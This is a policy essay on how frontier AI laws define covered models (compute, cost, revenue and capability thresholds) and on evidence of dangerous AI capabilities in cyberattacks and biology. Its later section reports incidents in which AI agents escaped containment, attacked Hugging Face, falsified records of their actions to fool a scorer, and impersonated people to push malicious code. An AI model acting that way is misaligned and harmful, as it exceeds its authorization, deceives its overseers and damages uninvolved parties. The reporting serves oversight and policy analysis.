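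Training no longer ends with the main run. Suppose the developer spends another 2 × 10^25 operations on later training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program reinforces whatever led to success. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count later training, so both would cover the model. The final SB 1047 had a separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, but it applied only to fine-tuning models the bill already covered. Coverage under SB 1047 would have depended on whether the later work counted as training the model or as fine-tuning a model still below the main threshold.

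This mattered less when legislators first proposed compute thresholds. The standard view then, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, was that about 99% of a model's compute went into the main training run. By July 2025, industry observers estimated that later training used 10 to 20% of the total, and they expected that share to grow. In the example, it is 18%.

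Other parts of the count are harder to settle. Developers often use one model to write practice material for the next. Writing text takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, since the parameters don't change, so a trillion-parameter model that writes 6 trillion tokens performs 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Including those operations brings the 9 × 10^25 model to 1.02 × 10^26, even without any later training. A crash that forces the developer to repeat an eighth of the main run would alone bring the total to about 1.01 × 10^26, although the repetition makes the model no more capable. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act mention neither case, but an explanatory recital in the European Union's AI Act lists generating synthetic data, such as this practice material, among the things to count.

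Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators can answer such questions, but worry that states will answer them differently, so that a model covered by the law in one state is not covered by an identically worded law in another. They also worry that companies will use the uncertainty to keep their models just below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes closing most of the gaps by counting everything a project spends, including on discarded branches and repeated computation. It exempts work done only to reduce risks to society and the compute used to create open resources that already existed.

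The exception for open resources is understandable, since a small company that downloads a free model did not pay to train it, but it could let a model cross the threshold with no developer responsible for it. Suppose one developer publishes the weights of the 9 × 10^25 model, and another company adds the 2 × 10^25 operations of later training. SB 53 seems to make the result a frontier model, because the total exceeds 10^26. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who used or intends to use that much compute, and arguably neither company did. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute, and in this example it takes 22%.

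### What the compute line misses

The more serious problem is that compute, even when counted exactly, is a poor guide to a model's abilities. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a far smaller version, o1-mini. Many people had predicted that the company's next frontier model would instead be much larger than GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, and that SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it.

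Models like o1 also do better when they reason for longer. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^14 operations to produce a thousand tokens of reasoning, and a thousand times as many to produce a million. The longer reasoning may greatly improve its performance on a hard problem, but its training compute, the only figure in the statute, stays the same.

Small models can also gain skill from large ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. Training a small model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the American threshold. SB 53 counts the compute that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", but the small model is a new model, so the compute used to train the large one probably does not count.

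Efficient training can have the same effect without a teacher model. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of 10^26 and a third of 10^25. The company estimated the cost of renting the computing power at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The model was competitive with the leading American models of the time on many benchmarks.

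According to Caputo (2025), as long as AI models became more capable mainly through larger main training runs, a government could see which companies were scaling up by tracking who bought computing power, and could roughly predict what the next model would be able to do. Caputo saw increasing evidence in early 2025 that this period was ending.

That argument shows that the threshold is a poor measure of capability, but it can still be good enough to identify the leading models. Reinforcement learning also takes computing power, which SB 53 counts. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to pass whatever threshold a legislature sets today. The models that fall below it are more likely to be cheaper ones that reach the same ability a year or two later. Missing those models matters little if a law is meant to reveal what the newest models can do, but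 it matters a lot if the law is meant to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation.

Meanwhile, the same line covers more and more models that are clearly not frontier models. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's 10^25 line. Outsiders have to estimate training compute because many leading developers do not publish it. Ball and Ramakrishnan could not say whether even the full-sized o1 and o3 exceeded 10^26. Developers can know the number in advance, so compute does well on the first item of the California department's list, but it does much less well on outside verification.

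### Money

The simplest protection for small developers is to exempt models that are cheap to train. SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million at average market prices on the day training began. A developer therefore could not avoid coverage by negotiating a discount. In June 2024 an Assembly committee reassured opponents that only future legislation could change the dollar figure, and the final text allowed it to be adjusted only for inflation.

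Computing tends to get cheaper, which weakens the exemption's connection to danger. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price then halves every two years. After six years, they would cost $12.5 million, and a developer would have to perform 8 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. The effective threshold would have risen eightfold without any official deciding that models trained with 10^26 operations had become safe. If training methods improved over the same period, those models would be more capable than before.

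SB 1047's fine-tuning rules had a stranger gap. The bill made the original developer responsible for certain modified copies of its model, called derivatives. In the June text, a fine-tuned copy counted if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The final text added that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded any fine-tune that cost $10 million or less, including a $50,000 job to remove a model's safeguards. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the amount appears to have been copied from the rule for when someone who modified a model counted as a developer themselves.

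A law can also base its threshold on the company's revenue instead of on the model. SB 53 gives its heavier duties to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act used the same amount, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Revenue is easy to audit, but a laboratory can spend billions of dollars of investors' money on a frontier model before it sells anything. Under SB 53, such a laboratory would have only the lighter duties. A company whose revenue jumped from $100 million one year to $5 billion the next would also have only the lighter duties until the following January.

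The July text of the FRONTIER Act adds spending to the test. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, whatever its finances. It becomes a large frontier developer if, over the preceding 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that each tier carries the duties of those below it. The bill measures the totals each month, so a company that grows quickly can take on new duties before the end of the year.

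The revenue floor averages about $17 million a year, far below California's $500 million, but a company must meet the spending condition as well as the revenue one. A laboratory that spent $10 billion and sold nothing would still be in the same bottom tier as a start-up that had trained a single model. Dropping the revenue condition would solve this. Spending is a better indicator than revenue of whether a company can build a frontier model, and a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI can afford an auditor.

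The definition of spending is also flawed because it includes money for security and evaluation. A company that spent $960 million building models could enter the large tier by spending another $40 million testing them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* excludes from its count work done only to reduce risks to society, which would avoid penalizing caution. But these sums are small compared with total spending, and an exemption would tempt companies to relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

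### Performance and capability tests

A law can avoid some of these problems by covering models based on what they can do. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model that could "reasonably be expected to have similar performance capabilities as assessed by commonly used benchmarks". A benchmark is a standard set of problems that developers use to compare models. This clause could have covered o1-mini, a distilled model or an unusually efficient one, because it applied regardless of how the developer achieved the performance.

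The standard would have been hard to obey. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed the bill, the leading models had used about a tenth of the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer would have had to compare its model with one that nobody was known to have trained. The committee also recorded an agreement to delete the words "in 2024" from the definition. With those words, the standard would stay at roughly what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, and smaller and smaller models would meet it as methods improved. Without them, the standard could rise each year with the performance of new models trained with 10^26 operations, and the law would stop covering models that only matched an older standard, even if they were still dangerous.

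Common benchmarks also measure general skill, so two models with the same mathematics score may differ greatly in how well they answer questions about viruses, especially if one developer removed the relevant papers from the training data. By June the clause was gone, and later versions of the bill relied on compute and cost.

The EU's AI Act uses both a description of performance and a threshold for training computation. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so the 9 × 10^25 model in the example would fall under the European rules but not the American ones. A developer can argue that its model should be exempt from the extra duties despite exceeding the threshold.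 The Commission can also apply them to a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, approves of a definition that moves with the frontier because it reserves exceptional rules for the few models that warrant them. That is reasonable if the rules are meant to watch for surprises, but it works less well if they are meant to prevent a particular harm. Suppose a model released in 2026 can coach a novice through making a pathogen. By 2029 it may be far behind the frontier and cheap enough to run on a rented machine, but it can still coach the novice. The California legislature recognized this difficulty in SB 53, where it found that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need another law.

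Of the triggers discussed here, a direct test for a dangerous capability is the most closely tied to the danger, and it avoids the question of who is ahead. The executive order of June 2026 uses this approach only for cyber capability, and has federal agencies set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that could break into a power company's network would qualify even if it were cheap, and a very large model without dangerous cyber capability would not.

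It also does worst on the California department's list. Nobody can apply the test until the model exists. Because the tests are classified, a developer may not be able to tell whether its model is covered, and the public cannot check the result. A hacking benchmark also does not measure what a model can do in biology. These defects are tolerable in an order that makes cooperation voluntary. They would be much more serious in a statute with fines, because a company would need to know whether the law covered its model before it could be punished for breaking it.

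In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it too early to write dangerous properties into a trigger, because people still disagreed about what the properties were and how to measure them. They added that such properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. The first point is now weaker for cyberattacks, because models have found and exploited unknown flaws and the government is building a test, but the second still holds. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a study of how to draft these definitions, discusses technical inputs, capability metrics and deployment context as possible elements. Legislators can combine these elements, using compute to decide which developers must run a test and the test result to decide what happens next. A developer would then know early that it has to look for danger, even though it cannot yet know what it will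 find.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying a frontier AI law to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development, or on computing, instead of deciding which models are dangerous enough to cover. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Regulators would examine each covered company's activities as a whole, as American regulators have long done with banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly.

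Under a law of this kind, OpenAI would be a covered company, and the regulator could ask about any of its models, including small ones like o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that it could also ask about things other than models, such as how a company protects secret training methods and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. Lawyers would not need to decide how much of a crashed training run to count.

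The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 adopt only part of this proposal. They sort companies by size, but they apply only to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. Suppose such a company distills its one frontier model into a small model that writes excellent attack code and took 6 × 10^24 operations to train. The framework wouldn't have to cover the small model, and SB 53 only encourages developers to report safety incidents with such models. A fully company-based law would cover the small model as another of the regulated company's products.

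A law that covers only large firms may miss dangerous models built elsewhere. A dozen people with an open model, a few million dollars and a collection of virology papers could produce something worse than anything a large developer would release, and no spending threshold high enough to spare ordinary start-ups would cover them. The legislature's finding about smaller companies in SB 53 applies even more strongly here. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not present their proposal as the only way to regulate AI, and they accept that new laws on harmful uses may be necessary. A law against building weapons would already apply to the dozen people, but it would not require them to test the model first.

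A law triggered by spending also has to specify which spending counts. A carmaker may spend more than a billion dollars on software for self-driving cars, and an advertising company may spend as much on predicting clicks. If all AI spending counts, the law covers both companies, although neither builds the general-purpose systems that worried the legislature. Counting only spending on frontier systems requires someone to define a frontier system. A company could also divide its spending among subsidiaries, which is why SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add up the figures for affiliates.

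A compute threshold has the same problem with small groups and is harder to measure, so these objections are not a reason to prefer it. They do suggest using one to decide which companies the law covers, because it is an easy way to exclude the carmaker, and then applying the law's duties to every general-purpose model those companies build. A regulator would still have to watch for dangers outside the law's coverage.

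The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, goes to the other extreme. It would bar developers from releasing any system trained with more than 10^26 operations until they had joined a federal testing program, and it has no revenue or cost test. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from a research institute concerned with AI catastrophe, calls the bill "an exciting step" with "a handful of small issues". The bill's definition of a developer may be a larger problem, because it includes anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce. If a developer published the weights of a model above the threshold, a two-person company that adapted it for law firms could have to join the program or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The definition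 would also cover the dozen people with the virology papers, if the model they started from was large enough.

### Who may move the line?

Any number in a statute will become wrong, and LawAI warns that discrete, quantitative thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete. The texts differ widely on who can correct these numbers.

| | Compute line | Money test | Who may change the compute line |
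|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final | 10^26 | Over $100 million in training compute | A state agency, yearly, with a new board's approval |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The legislature, on yearly advice from a department |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | Two higher tiers, by revenue and AI spending | A Commerce Department official, upward only |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | None | The Energy Secretary proposes; Congress must approve by law |
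| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | None | The European Commission |
| June 2026 executive order | None; a classified cyber benchmark instead | None | Federal agencies set the benchmark |

SB 1047 would have given officials the most power to change which models it covered. From 2027 the agency could have raised or lowered the compute threshold each year, and if it did nothing, the old threshold would have stayed in force. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is about as rigid, since changing its coverage would take a joint resolution, which needs a majority in both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature.

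A good argument for keeping the decision with elected legislators is that small-looking changes to a threshold can greatly expand a law's reach. Lowering a training compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations could bring dozens of new developers under a law, which looks more like new legislation than a routine update. However, Congress would have to act within months to keep up with new training methods, and it seldom does.

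The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives, since followed by a revised bill, lets the responsible official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years, and an increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication. The sponsors may have wanted to promise small developers that no official could bring them under the law without a vote in Congress, which is a fair promise.

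But the bill also instructs the official that the thresholds should cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms produce the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous skill is 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and halves each year. In 2028 it would be 5 × 10^25, half the threshold. The official's instructions would then call for lowering the threshold, but the official may only raise it. The states might not be able to step in either, because the bill would bar them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties related to catastrophic risk on frontier AI developers.

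Letting the official move the line in both directions would remove the contradiction, but it would mean giving up the promise to small developers. A power like the EU's to designate individual models could keep most of that promise. If tests showed that a model below the line had a dangerous capability, an official could bring that model under the law and publish the reasons, without covering every other model of its size. But its developer would have had no duty to run the tests. CAISI or outside researchers could test an open model, since anyone can download it. For a small model that a company keeps to itself, the government would have to rely on the company's cooperation or on a whistleblower.

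## What dangerous things can present AI systems already do?

All of these laws assume that some AI models are dangerous or soon will be, and the public evidence for this has grown a lot since 2024. Most of it is test scores. A score shows that a model can complete a set task under the tester's conditions, which are usually easier than real life. A controlled trial compares people who have a model with people who don't, so it directly measures how much the model helps. But trials are slow, and the models they test are often out of date by the time the results appear. A real incident proves that something can happen outside a laboratory but gives little idea of how often it will, and the company that built the model usually holds most of the records.

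### Cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023. When California debated SB 1047 in 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It offered access to a group that included Apple, Google and Microsoft so that they could repair important software, but did not release the model to the public. Anthropic (2026) explained that the model's abilities "could reshape cybersecurity". According to a technical post from the company, quoted in the blog post *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity* (brontosaurusrex, 2026), the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser when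 a user told it to. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

AISI's independent tests are stronger evidence than a company's own claims, because a company has reasons to make its product sound powerful. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

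Each of those tasks tests a skill in isolation. To see whether a model could combine such skills, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. The second simulation focuses on industrial systems, and the earlier version had failed to complete it.

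A success rate of three in ten is worrying because an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, five of them have a 1 − 0.7^5 = 83% chance of producing at least one success. This assumes that nobody reacts to the failed attempts. Nobody could in AISI's simulations, because the networks had no active defenders or defensive software. The model also started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, and could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

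Some of the tests are also becoming too easy. AISI tracks progress with a set of narrower tasks, six of which would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process, so these tasks can only establish a minimum for its ability.

#### Was Mythos overhyped?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects evidence from people who thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. AISLE, a start-up, said that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did notably better than earlier tools. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview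 on many tests and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release.

Epoch AI answers that finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills. The skeptics have a good case about finding them. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 organizations with access to Mythos Preview was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the organizations may have found more because they searched harder. Recognizing a flaw that someone else has found is easier than discovering it, so AISLE's result does not show that small models could have done the same work. The curl result is harder to dismiss, since it suggests that earlier tools had already found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could find.

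The evidence on exploiting flaws is much stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

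Some benchmarks had also become too easy to separate the best models. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% in Anthropic's tests, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Epoch AI thinks CyberGym scores are close to their practical maximum, because some of the problems are described too vaguely to solve as intended. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most concerned inside Anthropic by Mythos Preview's ability to turn separate weaknesses into parts of an attack and then combine them into a complete one.

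The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5 is evidence more about risk than about capability, because it may be due to the model's safeguards, quick fixes by defenders or a lack of interest among attackers. Epoch AI concludes that if these abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

#### Who has access, and what have they done?

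Mythos Preview led only briefly. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that within a month GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10. Open models are behind, but AISI found that they lagged on cyber tests by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. That comparison covers progress only up to February 2026, and AISI cautions that it does not predict whether open models will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview.

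By November 2026, the public could use a later model of the same family. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Since both have the same capabilities, the difference in risk depends on how well the safeguards and the vetting work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for the previous version (a jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). This is the developer's own assessment, and it covers only what people had found by then.

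People have used weaker models than these in real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its output. This account is Anthropic's own, and the attacks it describes took place some months before Mythos Preview existed.

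### Biological weapons

The trials available when SB 1047 was before the legislature gave little support to fears that AI could help people carry out biological attacks. They mostly tested how well people could find information and write plans, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In one, the research institute RAND had teams plan a biological attack with or without a chatbot and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. In another, OpenAI found that GPT-4 improved people's answers only slightly, if at all.

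Models have since done far better on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of them correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialties. The test involved no amateurs, so it doesn't show how much a model would help one. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and may lack the manual skill to carry out a right one.

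#### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them choose materials from a long list.

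A statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

On the main measure, four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Participants with AI did somewhat better on partial measures. Of those with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, which just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with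 a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the group with AI, people who used it more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Practical laboratory work may be easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The result does not prove that the models were useless, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The 95% range for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The invented example used earlier to explain marginal risk, an increase from 2% to 5%, is a factor of 2.5 and falls inside this range. The trial therefore cannot rule out an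 uplift that would more than double the number of successful attacks, but it does make a fivefold uplift for novices using mid-2025 models look unlikely.

The study's conditions were also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the separate tasks into a single project. But a real group could take longer than eight weeks, include someone with training, and get better at using the models. The models tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

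#### What the developers conclude

Developers have to make decisions about new models before anyone can run a trial like this. Many use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

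In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its models Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and in November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

The CB-1 judgment and the trial could both be right, because they concern different models and different people. Hong and colleagues tested systems from the summer of 2025 on people with almost no experience, while Anthropic assessed how useful models released a year later would be to someone with basic training. The CB-1 judgment still rests on weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide, and it comes from the company that sells the models.

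For CB-2, Anthropic had teams of specialists work with Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's safety report, quotes the main results. Twenty-seven of the 32 participants thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work originally done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered. It apparently saved skilled people a lot of time but did not supply the expertise they lacked.

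These figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model, and nobody said in advance what score would count as reaching the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but wants Anthropic to specify what result would have changed its conclusion. He also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a model that does reach the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, raises the issue of Anthropic's dependence on labor-intensive evaluations. To MCNAIR's knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dates from May 2026.

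*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 protections against both known and new weapons, although it had judged that the model reached only CB-1, the lower of the two thresholds. The post proposes adding warning levels between the two, which would at least make the reasons for such decisions visible.

#### Scientists who asked for help

In September 2026 Anthropic published case studies on the misuse of its models. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, five of them concern scientists who used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, also describes the users as scientists, and Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*,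 adds that the users included state-backed research groups.

"Could have supported" is a broad description, because research on a dangerous microbe may help make a vaccine as well as a weapon. The cases show that trained people ask AI models for help with such work, and a trial with novices reveals little about how much a model would help trained people. The cases do not show that anyone built a weapon, or how much difference Claude made.

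### Actions that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real software flaws. Each AI agent, a model that works through a task of many steps by itself, had to use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they got around both restrictions. Most of the agents that did so ran on a research model that the company had never planned to release.

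Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents turned a server meant for installing software into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers.

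METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of the tasks had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the hidden data by a shortcut, but the reasoning they wrote while working shows that they expected the scoring program to reject it. OpenAI's scoring program did not check for the shortcut, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

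The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized", but the agents carried on. Some also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. In the cases METR saw, the reasoning was about fooling the scoring program, not people.

OpenAI says its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. Other agents gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. An OpenAI team had noticed activity on an earlier message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand its significance. The company traced the break-in to its own agents only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

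#### How much does the incident prove?

METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand transcripts, so their account of what the agents did is fairly solid. But they had agreed with OpenAI to answer only seven questions about a range of dates OpenAI chose, and the company could remove non-public information from the report. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable", and they could not run the main model themselves. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or how the behavior arose in training. Forlini (2026) also lists matters OpenAI had still not disclosed, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

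Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models carried out an entire break-in to an uninvolved party's systems by themselves. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, blames how OpenAI managed its systems and objects to what it considers inflated claims about such events.

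Poor containment is a better explanation of how the agents got out than of what they did next. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards, given the agents hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and missed early signs of trouble. Few users could recreate those conditions. But nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

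A separate case the same month makes it harder to treat the behavior as one company's mistake. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models, with internet access and without the usual filters, attempted a hacking challenge a total of 122 times. AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

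In the most serious run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The evidence from AISI's incident has some of the same weaknesses. It was also a hacking test with safeguards turned off, and in several runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible. AISI cannot say how likely the behavior is elsewhere, or whether the agent was treating the people it contacted as part of a fictional exercise. However, the agent behaved this way even in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The one-in-five figure applies only to Mythos 5 in this test and does not show what the public version would do for an ordinary user.

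In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misconduct from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Both incidents resemble conduct that SB 53 describes, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. As far as anyone has reported, neither came close to causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In both cases, people regained control within days of noticing the problem.

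AI might also speed up its own development. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI makes research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times. He thinks this should have led Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5.2 had reached one of the company's autonomy thresholds, but Anthropic decided it had not. In September the company had described Mythos 5.1 as much less capable than its human researchers. A tool can double the speed of research without being able to replace the researchers, so the disagreement is partly about whether the threshold should measure speed or the ability to replace people.

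### Status of each threat in December 2026

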